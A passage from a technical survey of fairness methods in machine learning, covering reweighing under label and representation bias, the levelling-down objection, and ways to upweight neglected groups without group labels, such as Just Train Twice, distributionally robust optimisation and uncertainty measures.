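In the condition shown in the table, 10.7% of the whole population has the illness. Reweighing gives a minority member with the illness a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, and one without it 89.3/86.5, or 1.03. The odds of illness among the minority in the training data therefore fall by about a quarter. For a logistic regression that uses group membership as an input, Ionescu and colleagues show that this shifts the log-odds of every prediction for group g by the same amount:

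$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid G=g), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The shift is −0.26 for the minority and +0.08 for the majority. With a 50% cut-off, reweighing has the same effect as flagging minority members only if their original predicted risk is above 57%, and majority members only if theirs is above 48%.

Overall prevalence is an average weighted by group size, so it lies closer to the majority's prevalence than to the minority's, and the smaller group has further to move. For the group with the higher prevalence, the shift was only −0.07 if it formed the majority, between −0.16 and −0.18 with groups of equal size, and −0.26 if it formed the minority.

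The formula is exact only in large samples, and only if the logistic model is correct. The simulated groups also differed only in prevalence. Hospitals often leave race out of their models. Group differences then enter through correlated variables, which might change how the harm from reweighting is divided between the groups.

### When the records are wrong

All of this assumes that the groups' true prevalences differ. If they are the same and the records understate one group's, equalising the rates corrects that error. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when reweighting recovers the classifier that would be best on accurate data.

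In this model, the best classifier labels the same fraction p of each group positive and is wrong with the same probability η in both. Group A's data are accurate, but group B's data have one of two biases. With under-representation bias, each positive example stays in the data with probability β. With labelling bias, each positive example has a negative label with probability ν.

Suppose group B has 1,000 members, p is 0.5, η is 0.2, and half the positives have the wrong label. The table shows the number of positives and negatives on each side of the best classifier's boundary.

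| Group B | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 400 positive, 100 negative | 100 positive, 400 negative |
| Recorded labels | 200 positive, 300 negative | 50 positive, 450 negative |
| Recorded positives weighted by 3 | 600 positive, 300 negative | 150 positive, 450 negative |

Negatives outnumber positives on both sides in the recorded data, so ERM would label everyone in group B negative. Blum and Stangl multiply the weight of B's positives by a factor Z, chosen so that positives make up the same share of B as of A. If that share is q, then

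$$Z = \frac{1-q(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-q)}$$

Here q is 0.5, so Z is 3. The factor must be large enough to restore a positive majority on the positive side, but not so large that it creates one on the negative side:

$$\frac{1}{(1-\eta)(1-\nu)} - 1 \;<\; Z \;<\; \frac{1}{\eta(1-\nu)} - 1$$

The limits in this example are 1.5 and 9, and 3 lies between them. Blum and Stangl prove that Z meets both conditions in their model whenever η is below one half and ν is below one. Under-representation is simpler to correct because each remaining positive gets an importance weight of 1/β.

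Kamiran and Calders' formula is less reliable here because it moves both groups to the overall positive rate instead of moving B's rate to A's. Suppose the two groups are the same size and 80% of the people in B who are truly positive are labeled negative. The formula then weights B's positive labels 3.9 times as heavily as its negative labels. This is below the lower limit of 5.25, so ERM would still label everyone in B negative. Matching A's rate gives a factor of 9, which is enough.

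Reweighting can fail completely when both faults occur together. Suppose group B has 800 members, of whom 200 are truly positive, and the best classifier makes no errors. If two thirds of the negatives are missing and half the positives are labeled negative, the data contain 100 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives. Group B is then 25% positive, the same as group A, so reweighting changes nothing. On these data, the best classifier makes 100 errors in B, and so does a classifier that labels everyone in B negative, so ERM could select either. Training under an equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best classifier if, for instance, B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter.

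These results are for unlimited data and depend on the two groups having equal true rates. Blum and Stangl chose the equal-rates assumption deliberately, because accuracy and fairness can conflict without it. Ionescu and colleagues drop this assumption in their simulation.

### Estimating weights from biased labels

A developer rarely knows ν or β. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, estimate the weights by assuming that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness rule and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as possible, given some amount of bias. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true labels then have the form

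$$y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\, c_k(x,y)\Big)$$

where each c_k expresses one fairness constraint and λ_k is an unknown coefficient. Because the two sets of labels differ only by a factor, weighting the recorded examples by that factor, suitably normalised, is equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different mix of inputs.

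For demographic parity with groups that do not overlap, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set every λ to 0 and train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Measure how far each group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate.
3. Raise λ for groups below the overall rate and lower it for groups above.
4. Give each group's positive examples a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its negative examples 1/(1 + e^λ), then retrain and return to step 2.

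If λ reaches 1.1, positives count three times as much as negatives, as in the example above. Hu and colleagues tested this method under the name label bias correction.

Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy on correct test labels was 88.2% with ordinary training, 96.2% with their weights and 97.9% with the true training labels. The test favoured their method, since they supplied the target that 10% of the digits should be twos.

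Nobody can supply that figure for real data. In a dataset of US communities, where the task was to predict high crime, the method cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. Many of the new "errors" could be correct predictions if the records are badly biased, but they are ordinary mistakes if the communities really do differ. The error rate cannot distinguish the two cases because it is measured against those same records.

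### Guarantees for under-represented groups

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, prove a guarantee for Kamiran and Calders' formula that does not require equal true rates. They assume that one label in the disadvantaged group is under-represented by a factor β. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest, in the original population. For any classifier, the reweighed loss on the biased data stays within fixed multiples of the ordinary loss on the original data:

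$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4} \;\le\; \frac{\text{reweighed loss on the biased data}}{\text{ordinary loss on the original data}} \;\le\; \frac{4}{\alpha}$$

Neither multiple depends on β, so the bounds hold however few examples remain. A second theorem shows that, with enough data, the trained classifier's loss on the original population is at most 16/α³ times the lowest achievable loss, plus a small error term.

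That factor is too loose to be of much practical use. It is 16 when all combinations are equal in size and 128 when α is 0.5. For the population in the table from Ionescu and colleagues, α is 0.0375 and the factor is about 300,000. The data requirement does depend on β. With α at 0.5 and only a tenth of the positives left, keeping the error term below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 300 million examples.

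The theorems also do not cover labelling bias, and they assume that the remaining examples in each combination are typical of those removed. They bound the average loss over everyone, so a small group can still have a large loss.

The experiments in the same paper are more encouraging. Sharma and colleagues removed or mislabelled training examples in four real datasets and one synthetic one, using 110 settings for each, and left the test data unchanged. The three most stable fairness methods as the bias increased were reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's method, and exponentiated gradient, which trains under fairness constraints. Reweighing was generally less fair than the other two under combined under-representation, so it was stable partly because its fairness stayed mediocre.

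### Postpartum depression

Whether rates of postpartum depression differ by race and ethnicity is debated. Hospital records do not settle the question because patients from minority groups are less likely to be screened or treated, so their cases are less likely to be recorded. *Preparing for the bedside*, which describes a risk model for a US health system, applied Kamiran and Calders' weights to white and non-white patients. The researchers thought the recorded rates probably reflected treatment rather than prevalence.

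Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients belong to a minority group, and the records show depression in 7% of minority patients and 10% of majority patients. Reweighing moves both groups to the overall rate of 9.4%. If the records are accurate, this overstates the minority's risk and causes the model to miss more cases in the majority. If clinicians recorded only half of the minority's cases, the minority's true rate is 14%, so 9.4% is closer than 7% but still too low.

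If the hospital screens everyone and records the full 14%, the overall rate becomes 10.8%, and the same formula lowers the minority's rate instead of raising it. The patients are the same, but the correction now causes the harm that Ionescu and colleagues measured.

Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, used screening questionnaire scores to define depression in 19,430 patients. They found higher positive screen rates and lower false negative rates for racial and ethnic minority groups, and did not find the historical bias against these groups. Their models were modestly accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.60 to 0.64. Still, the choice of label matters here at least as much as the choice of weights.

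### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a system that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers can flag more borderline Black patients, though this causes some false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, developers can still narrow the gap by flagging fewer white patients. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer without helping any Black patients.

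The authors argue that common methods tend to raise one group's results and lower the other's because these methods are designed to equalize the groups with the least loss of accuracy. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Raising one group a little and lowering the other a little therefore reduces accuracy less than raising one group all the way. When the authors ran AIF360's sample code for reweighing, women's results improved and men's got worse.

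In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme result. They tested seven kinds of fairness method, including oversampling, on CelebA. Averaged over 13 labels, every one lowered accuracy for both men and women compared with ordinary training, and the gaps shrank because the better-off sex lost more. Large networks make few training errors for a method to correct, but a method can still shrink the gap on new data by making the network worse overall. This finding concerns groups defined by sex alone. For groups that combine sex with the label, Zietlow and colleagues say a real trade-off remains, which fits the large worst-group gains that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the same dataset.

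One reply is that equality is valuable in itself, so a levelled-down result is better in at least one respect. Few philosophers think this settles the matter, since most egalitarians also care about how well off people are. A more practical reply is that some goods are scarce. If a college has a fixed sports budget, women's teams can gain only if men's teams lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, but point out that accurate diagnosis is not scarce in the same way, because detecting a man's cancer does not prevent anyone from detecting a woman's.

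They also consider levelling down as a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. A developer could similarly degrade a model for a company's most profitable customers until the company fixed it for everyone else. This would be deliberate and temporary, whereas most levelling down in machine learning is unintended and goes unnoticed.

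*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends equality between groups as a check for structural injustice rather than a theory of how to distribute benefits. On this view, a gap between groups is a reason to investigate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept parity measures for diagnosis but object to using them to choose which model to deploy.

The minority's extra missed cases in the simulation are consistent with the objection. A developer could have given the majority the same benefit without those extra missed cases by lowering the majority's cut-off to 48% and leaving the minority's at 50%. This would have produced more positive predictions overall, so the scarcity reply applies if the clinic cannot see more patients.

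Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level, such as an 80% true positive rate. Lowering another group's rate does not help meet this requirement. On the Adult census data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to men's without changing men's. Minimum rate constraints usually reduce overall accuracy more than ordinary parity methods do, but they showed this trade-off only on training data.

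### Figures that reveal the problem

A gap between two groups can shrink because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group gets worse. It can also grow while both groups improve. When Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic faces to 10,000 training images, accuracy for the worse-off sex rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, and average accuracy also rose, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

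They recommend judging a model by its worst group instead. That would reveal a method that harms everyone, but not the harm in the simulation. The majority had the higher false negative rate both before and after reweighing. Its rate fell from 41.0% to 38.9%, so the worst-group figure improved even though the minority lost 82 cases per 10,000.

To find out whether reweighing makes a model miss more cases in a group, a developer has to compare that group's false negative rate on held-out data before and after reweighing. The developer also needs the false positive rates, because a model can bring any group's false negative rate to zero by flagging everyone. Small groups with a high recorded prevalence are likely to have more missed cases after reweighing, so a developer can identify them in advance. If the records may be wrong, all of these figures may be wrong too, and the developer needs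 a sample with better labels, such as screening scores for undiagnosed patients.

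## How can loss identify the examples to upweight?

Reweighing, inverse-frequency weighting and Group DRO all need a group label for every training example, and developers often do not have them. Labels can be expensive to collect. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) points out that annotators labelling data for a toxicity classifier would have to record every identity that each comment mentions. Privacy concerns and the law can also keep developers from collecting labels. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) cites the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which sets stricter conditions for collecting protected attributes. It also cites US credit rules, which generally bar lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless they need the information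 to test compliance with fair lending law. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not do.

The loss on each training example, by contrast, is always available.

### Why errors point to a neglected group

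A model that relies on a shortcut is wrong exactly when the shortcut points to the wrong label. For example, a bird classifier that looks only at the background will misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Its errors therefore identify these two small groups, even if nobody has recorded the backgrounds.

Loss can identify the examples to upweight only if the model learns the shortcut before anything better, and only until it memorises the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Networks that fit almost every training example, like those of Sagawa and colleagues, leave almost no errors for identifying these examples. Most loss-based methods therefore examine the model early in training or limit what it can learn. Mislabelled examples can also have high loss, and loss alone cannot distinguish them from correctly labelled examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

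### Weights from each example's own loss

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, is the simplest method. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

Focal loss multiplies the ordinary cross-entropy loss by a weight of (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With γ at 2, an example with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81, which is 81 times the weight of 0.01 for an example with p = 0.9. The weight depends only on how difficult the example is for the model, so there is no guarantee for any group.

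Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, do prove a guarantee. They assume that the developer knows a lower limit, α, on the smallest group's share of the data, but not who belongs to it. Training then minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings Q of the data distribution P that stay within a certain distance of it:

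$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}(\theta) = \sup_{Q:\;D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\,\le\, r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell], \qquad r = \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)^2$$

The distance is the average squared difference between the weights and 1. Counting only one group's members is a reweighting of the data, and r is large enough to allow this reweighting for every group. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as any group's loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on every group's loss.

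The worst-case weights have a simple form. Examples with a loss below a threshold η get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far they exceed it:

$$w_i \propto \max(\ell_i - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, examples with losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 have weights in the ratio 0 : 0.2 : 1. A smaller α allows more extreme reweightings, which raises the threshold and concentrates training on fewer examples. The upper bound is tightest when losses differ more between groups than within them. If every group has a similar mix of easy and hard examples, the method upweights hard examples from all of them.

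Hashimoto and colleagues also worried about what happens after deployment. People with a minority accent may stop using a speech recogniser that keeps misunderstanding them, which leaves less data from their group for training the next version. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ERM, random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, training then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared. In a text autocomplete task with crowdworkers, their method made minority users more satisfied on average than ERM did and reduced this feedback effect.

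A related objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the loss over only the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. If α is small, each update uses very few examples, which can reduce accuracy. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Alpha and Prejudice* that an example can have a large loss but a gradient of zero, in which case extra weight has no effect on the model. They instead weight each example by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of the highest-loss examples, and give no weight to examples whose gradients point the other way.

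They also show how a developer could estimate α without learning anyone's group. Each person flips a coin. On tails, they say truthfully whether they are female. On heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails, so no single answer reveals much about the person who gave it. If a share β answers "female", the estimated share of women is 2β − ½. For example, if 30% answer "female", the estimate is 10%.

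### Learning from Failure

Instead of using the losses of the model in training, a developer can train a second model to rely on the shortcut. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains the two side by side. The biased model f_B uses generalised cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

The gradient of generalized cross-entropy equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled class. When q = 0.7, this factor is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The biased model therefore learns mostly from examples it already gets right, which strengthens whatever rule it learned first.

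The other model, f_D, trains on weighted examples. Writing ℓ_B and ℓ_D for the two models' cross-entropy losses on an example, its weight is

$$w = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

Suppose the biased model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 of being a waterbird, and the other model gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.77. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7, the weight is 0.13.

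Later tests of the method gave mixed results. In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.4% to 68.0%, but lowered it on CelebA hair colour from 41.0% to 34.2%. They attribute the CelebA result to the released code, which fixes the network's features and trains only the final layer. When they first trained an ordinary model fully and then applied the method to its final layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 58.0%.

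### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues simplified the idea by training the two models one after the other and setting the weights once:

1. Train an identification model with ERM and stop after T steps.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
3. Train a new model with the errors upweighted by a factor λ:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

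In practice, they upsample, so the new model sees each error λ times per pass through the data and every other example once.

Suppose there are 950 majority examples and 50 minority examples. The first model misclassifies 19 of the majority, or 2%, and 30 of the minority, or 60%.

| | Majority | Minority | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Errors of the first model | 19 | 30 | 61% |
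| Total weight with λ = 20 | 1,311 | 620 | 32% |

The minority's total weight is 30 × 20 for its errors plus 20 for its other members, or 620, and the majority's is 19 × 20 plus 931, or 1,311. Upweighting the errors therefore raises the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to 32% without using group labels. The share cannot exceed 61%, the minority's share of the errors, however large λ is. Reaching 50% would take a λ of about 83, and the 49 errors would then make up 81% of the total weight.

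This method also gives some minority examples more weight than others. The 20 that the first model classified correctly together make up 1% of the total weight, whereas inverse-frequency weighting would give all 50 the same weight.

The result depends heavily on when the first model stops training. If it stopped earlier, with 190 majority errors and 45 minority errors, minority examples would make up only 19% of the error set and have 17% of the weight. If it trained until it fit every example, the error set would be empty and the second model would be trained with ordinary ERM.

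On four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues report that it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. The worst-group figures below are from a comparison in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
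|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 47% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 57.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

Just Train Twice closed less than half of the gap on MultiNLI, a weaker result than its average. It did substantially better than CVaR in Liu and colleagues' tests. Both upweight examples with high losses, but CVaR picks a new set at every step, while Just Train Twice keeps the set from the first model.

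### Upweighting regions instead of single examples

Lahoti and colleagues wanted to avoid chasing isolated hard examples, many of which may simply be outliers. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning, assigns weights through a second model, the adversary, which takes an example's features and label as input. The adversary outputs a number f between 0 and 1, and the weight is

$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j} f(x_j,y_j)}$$

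Training alternates between updating the classifier to lower the weighted loss and updating the adversary to raise it. If the adversary outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 for four examples, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 in the formula ensures that every example contributes to the loss.

The adversary was a linear model in the main experiments, so it could only raise the weights of a whole region of the data, such as people with certain jobs and a high income, rather than the weight of a single odd example. The method therefore depends on protected groups being at least partly identifiable from the other features and the labels.

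Lahoti and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each sex and race group on Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, a dataset on law school admissions. The table shows the lowest AUC for any group. For Hashimoto and colleagues' method, it shows results for the version tuned for the best overall result, which was the stronger of the two tested.

| Dataset | ERM | Hashimoto and colleagues | Adversarial reweighting |
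|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The worst group gained little on the first two datasets, but the smallest group on Adult improved more, from 0.875 to 0.942. On COMPAS, the worst group did slightly worse than with ERM. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that noisy labels partly explain this, and that the groups there are harder to identify from the other features. A linear model predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS and 90% on Adult. If one race makes up most of the Adult data, these figures exaggerate the difference, because always guessing that race would usually be correct.

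The method does more than find neglected groups. On the Adult dataset, where 23% of people have a high income, it gave high weights to all the high-income examples, including those the classifier got right. Some of its benefit may therefore come from balancing the classes.

Seo and colleagues look for regions in a different way, by clustering. They train an ordinary model for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and then group the training examples within each class by the similarity of their features. Blond men and blond women tend to fall into different clusters even though the model never saw a label for sex. A second model then trains with a weight for each cluster k:

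$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{\text{number of examples in cluster } k}$$

Each example in a cluster of 100 with an average loss of 0.5 gets 45 times the weight of an example in a cluster of 900 with an average loss of 0.1. The smaller cluster size contributes a factor of 9, and the higher loss contributes a factor of 5. The weights change during training as the losses change.

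Across 22 CelebA attributes that correlate with sex, this raised average worst-group accuracy from 39.9% to 69.8%, about the same as Group DRO's 69.7%. On Waterbirds, it reached 71.4%, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary model and 80.8% for Group DRO.

Seo and colleagues also tested the two parts of the weight separately on hair colour. Worst-group accuracy was 57.4% with loss alone, 76.6% with size alone and 82.5% with both. Cluster size was therefore more useful than loss once the clusters approximated the real groups.

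### When the developer knows the shortcut

In natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, researchers often know which shortcut to expect. If most words in the second sentence also appear in the first, models tend to predict that the second follows from the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" share almost all their words, but the second does not follow from the first.

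*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) compares ways to correct this. Each starts with a bias model, a weak classifier that uses only features such as the percentage of shared words. The probability β that it gives to the correct label measures how easily an example can be solved with the shortcut. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) calls β the example's bias degree.

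The most direct use of β is to give each example a weight of 1 − β, so an example that the shortcut solves with 90% confidence counts for 0.1. Another method, product of experts, combines the main model's probabilities p with the bias model's probabilities b during training:

$$p' = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Suppose the bias model gives a probability of 0.8 to entailment and 0.1 to each of the other two labels, while the main model gives one third to each of the three. The combined probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If entailment is correct, the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.22 and the main model learns little from the example, but the loss rises to 2.30 if another label is correct. Only the main model's predictions are used at test time.

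Utama and colleagues trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. Product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI by 1.6 points. Downweighting easy examples reduces the effective amount of training data, so their own method keeps every example at full weight and trains the model to be less confident on those the shortcut solves. It reached 69.1% on HANS without lowering accuracy on MultiNLI. Reweighting alone reached 65.3%, also without lowering MultiNLI accuracy.

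The drop in accuracy is larger when the shortcut solves most of the data. In a dataset of question pairs, where the task is to identify duplicates, word overlap alone solved almost 80% of the training examples. On test pairs with many shared words, product of experts partly replaced the model's bias toward answering "duplicate" with the opposite bias. Accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 9.8% to 49.9%, but accuracy on duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

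### Finding the examples without choosing when to stop

Just Train Twice requires someone to choose when to stop training the first model. In *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023) use the model's features to make this choice. At each epoch, they measure how far the misclassified examples lie from the region of their correct class. They assume the model relies most on the shortcut when the average distance peaks, and take the errors from that epoch. Within each class, they give the correctly classified and misclassified examples equal total weight. If the 1,000 examples above formed one class, each of the 49 errors would have about 19 times the weight of a correct example, close to the factor of 20 chosen by hand.

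More recent methods use a fully trained model. *Let Samples Speak* compares each example's features with the average features of each class. If an example is closer to another class's average than to its own class's, the method assigns it to the minority. Li and colleagues prove that this separates the groups in a simplified model of the data if the shortcut feature is strong enough. When the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, it must be only about 1.05 times as strong as the genuine feature, but at 60% it must be more than 2.2 times as strong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker biases.

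On Waterbirds, balancing the groups found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9%, and then removing the shortcut from the features raised it to about 91%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%. The method learns its feature transformation from validation data, so it probably benefits from the even split of backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set.

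Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, assumes that a network memorises the examples its shortcut gets wrong, and that its predictions on memorised examples change easily. The method blurs each training image and checks whether the prediction changes. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of images in the two small groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land), but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

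Of the 462 flagged images, only 169 came from the small groups, a precision of 36.6%, because the large groups have so many more images. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the resulting groups equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. Flagging majority images did little harm because it only gave some of them more weight than they needed. But Kumar tested only one dataset, one random seed and one amount of blur, and did not directly compare the method with other detection methods.

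*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more similar an example's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the training data at the median of this measure and trains the model to perform consistently on both halves. In one test, examples that contradicted the shortcut made up 68% of the low half and 1% of the high half, which implies that they made up about 35% of all examples. In Waterbirds, only 5% of examples contradict the shortcut, so they would make up only 10% of the low half even if the split put all of them there.

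### The group labels that remain

Most of these methods train without group labels but still use them for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point, upweighting factor, learning rate and regularisation strength by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They found these labels essential for tuning Just Train Twice and similar methods. Tuning for average accuracy instead would tend to favour settings close to ERM, because upweighting usually lowers average accuracy.

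| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | For every example | For tuning |
| Just Train Twice | None | For tuning and stopping |
| ProME | None | For fitting the final layer, tuning and selection |
| Adversarial reweighting | None | None |
| *Let Samples Speak* | None | None |
| Perturbation | None | None |

Published comparisons disagree on whether Just Train Twice uses group labels for validation. *Let Samples Speak* lists it as using none, which contradicts the method's own paper. Wang and colleagues sort methods by label access more carefully, and list both Just Train Twice and automatic feature reweighting, a related method that adjusts only the final layer, as using validation labels for model selection.

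ProME itself uses many more labels. It refits the final layer on validation data, giving each group equal weight, and selects the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the same data. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% on three datasets, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, although the earlier figures come from other papers with different set-ups. In a matched test, Wang and colleagues compared splits based on the model in training with splits based on a separate, fixed model. Before the refit, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the model in training and 69.0% with the fixed model. After it, the figures were 90.3% and 90.6%, so the labelled validation data had removed the advantage of the better detection method.

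A validation set needs far fewer labels than a training set, but it must contain enough people from the smallest group. If that group is 5% of the population, a random sample of 200 will include about 10 of them, and changing one prediction will move the group's measured accuracy by about 10 points. Sampling more from small groups would work better, but it requires knowing who belongs to them.

Tuning without group labels is possible. Lahoti and colleagues chose their settings by the overall area under the ROC curve (AUC) and used sex and race only to evaluate the results. On COMPAS, the overall AUC barely changed, from 0.748 with ERM to 0.743 with their method, while the worst group's AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658. A developer without group labels could not have measured the worst group's decline.

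## Can uncertainty separate underrepresented examples from mislabelled ones?

Loss-based methods such as Just Train Twice upweight mislabelled examples along with neglected ones, which teaches the model the annotators' mistakes.

In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, the first model made 49 errors, 30 of them on the minority. If annotators had mislabelled 50 of the majority examples that the model classified correctly, and its predictions stayed the same, those 50 would count as errors and the minority's share of the errors would fall from 61% to 30%. With a weight of 20 on each error, the minority would have 22% of the total weight instead of 32%, and the 50 mislabelled examples would have 35%.

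The problem is worse when the neglected group is tiny. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped a random share of the training labels in Waterbirds. Flipping 10% of them turns about 350 landbirds on land into "waterbirds", while only about 50 real waterbirds on land keep their label. A model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both groups, so both count as errors. Jo and colleagues cite figures from an earlier paper in which the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 84.6% with the original labels to 56.5% with 10% flipped and 6.0% with 20%.

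### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. A small group has little data, while random labelling mistakes are noise. In principle, then, epistemic uncertainty should be high for the small group and low for mislabelled examples from a large one.

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare several networks that all fit the training data. Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, use a measure called BALD. It starts from the entropy H of the average prediction, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and subtracts the average entropy of the T individual predictions p_j:

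$$\text{epistemic} = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} p_j\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} H[p_j]$$

Suppose two networks each give a probability that an image shows a waterbird, and "waterbird" is the recorded label in all three cases below.

| Image | The two predictions | Average loss | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred bird | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
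| Waterbird on land | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Mislabelled landbird on land | 0.05, 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The mislabelled landbird has the highest loss, but the real waterbird has the highest epistemic uncertainty. The networks make similar predictions for the landbird because they were trained on many similar images with the right label.

This only works if the networks disagree about the minority example and do not memorise the wrong label. If both networks relied on the background, both would give the real waterbird a probability of 0.05, and their predictions would not distinguish it from the mislabelled landbird.

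### Weighting examples by disagreement

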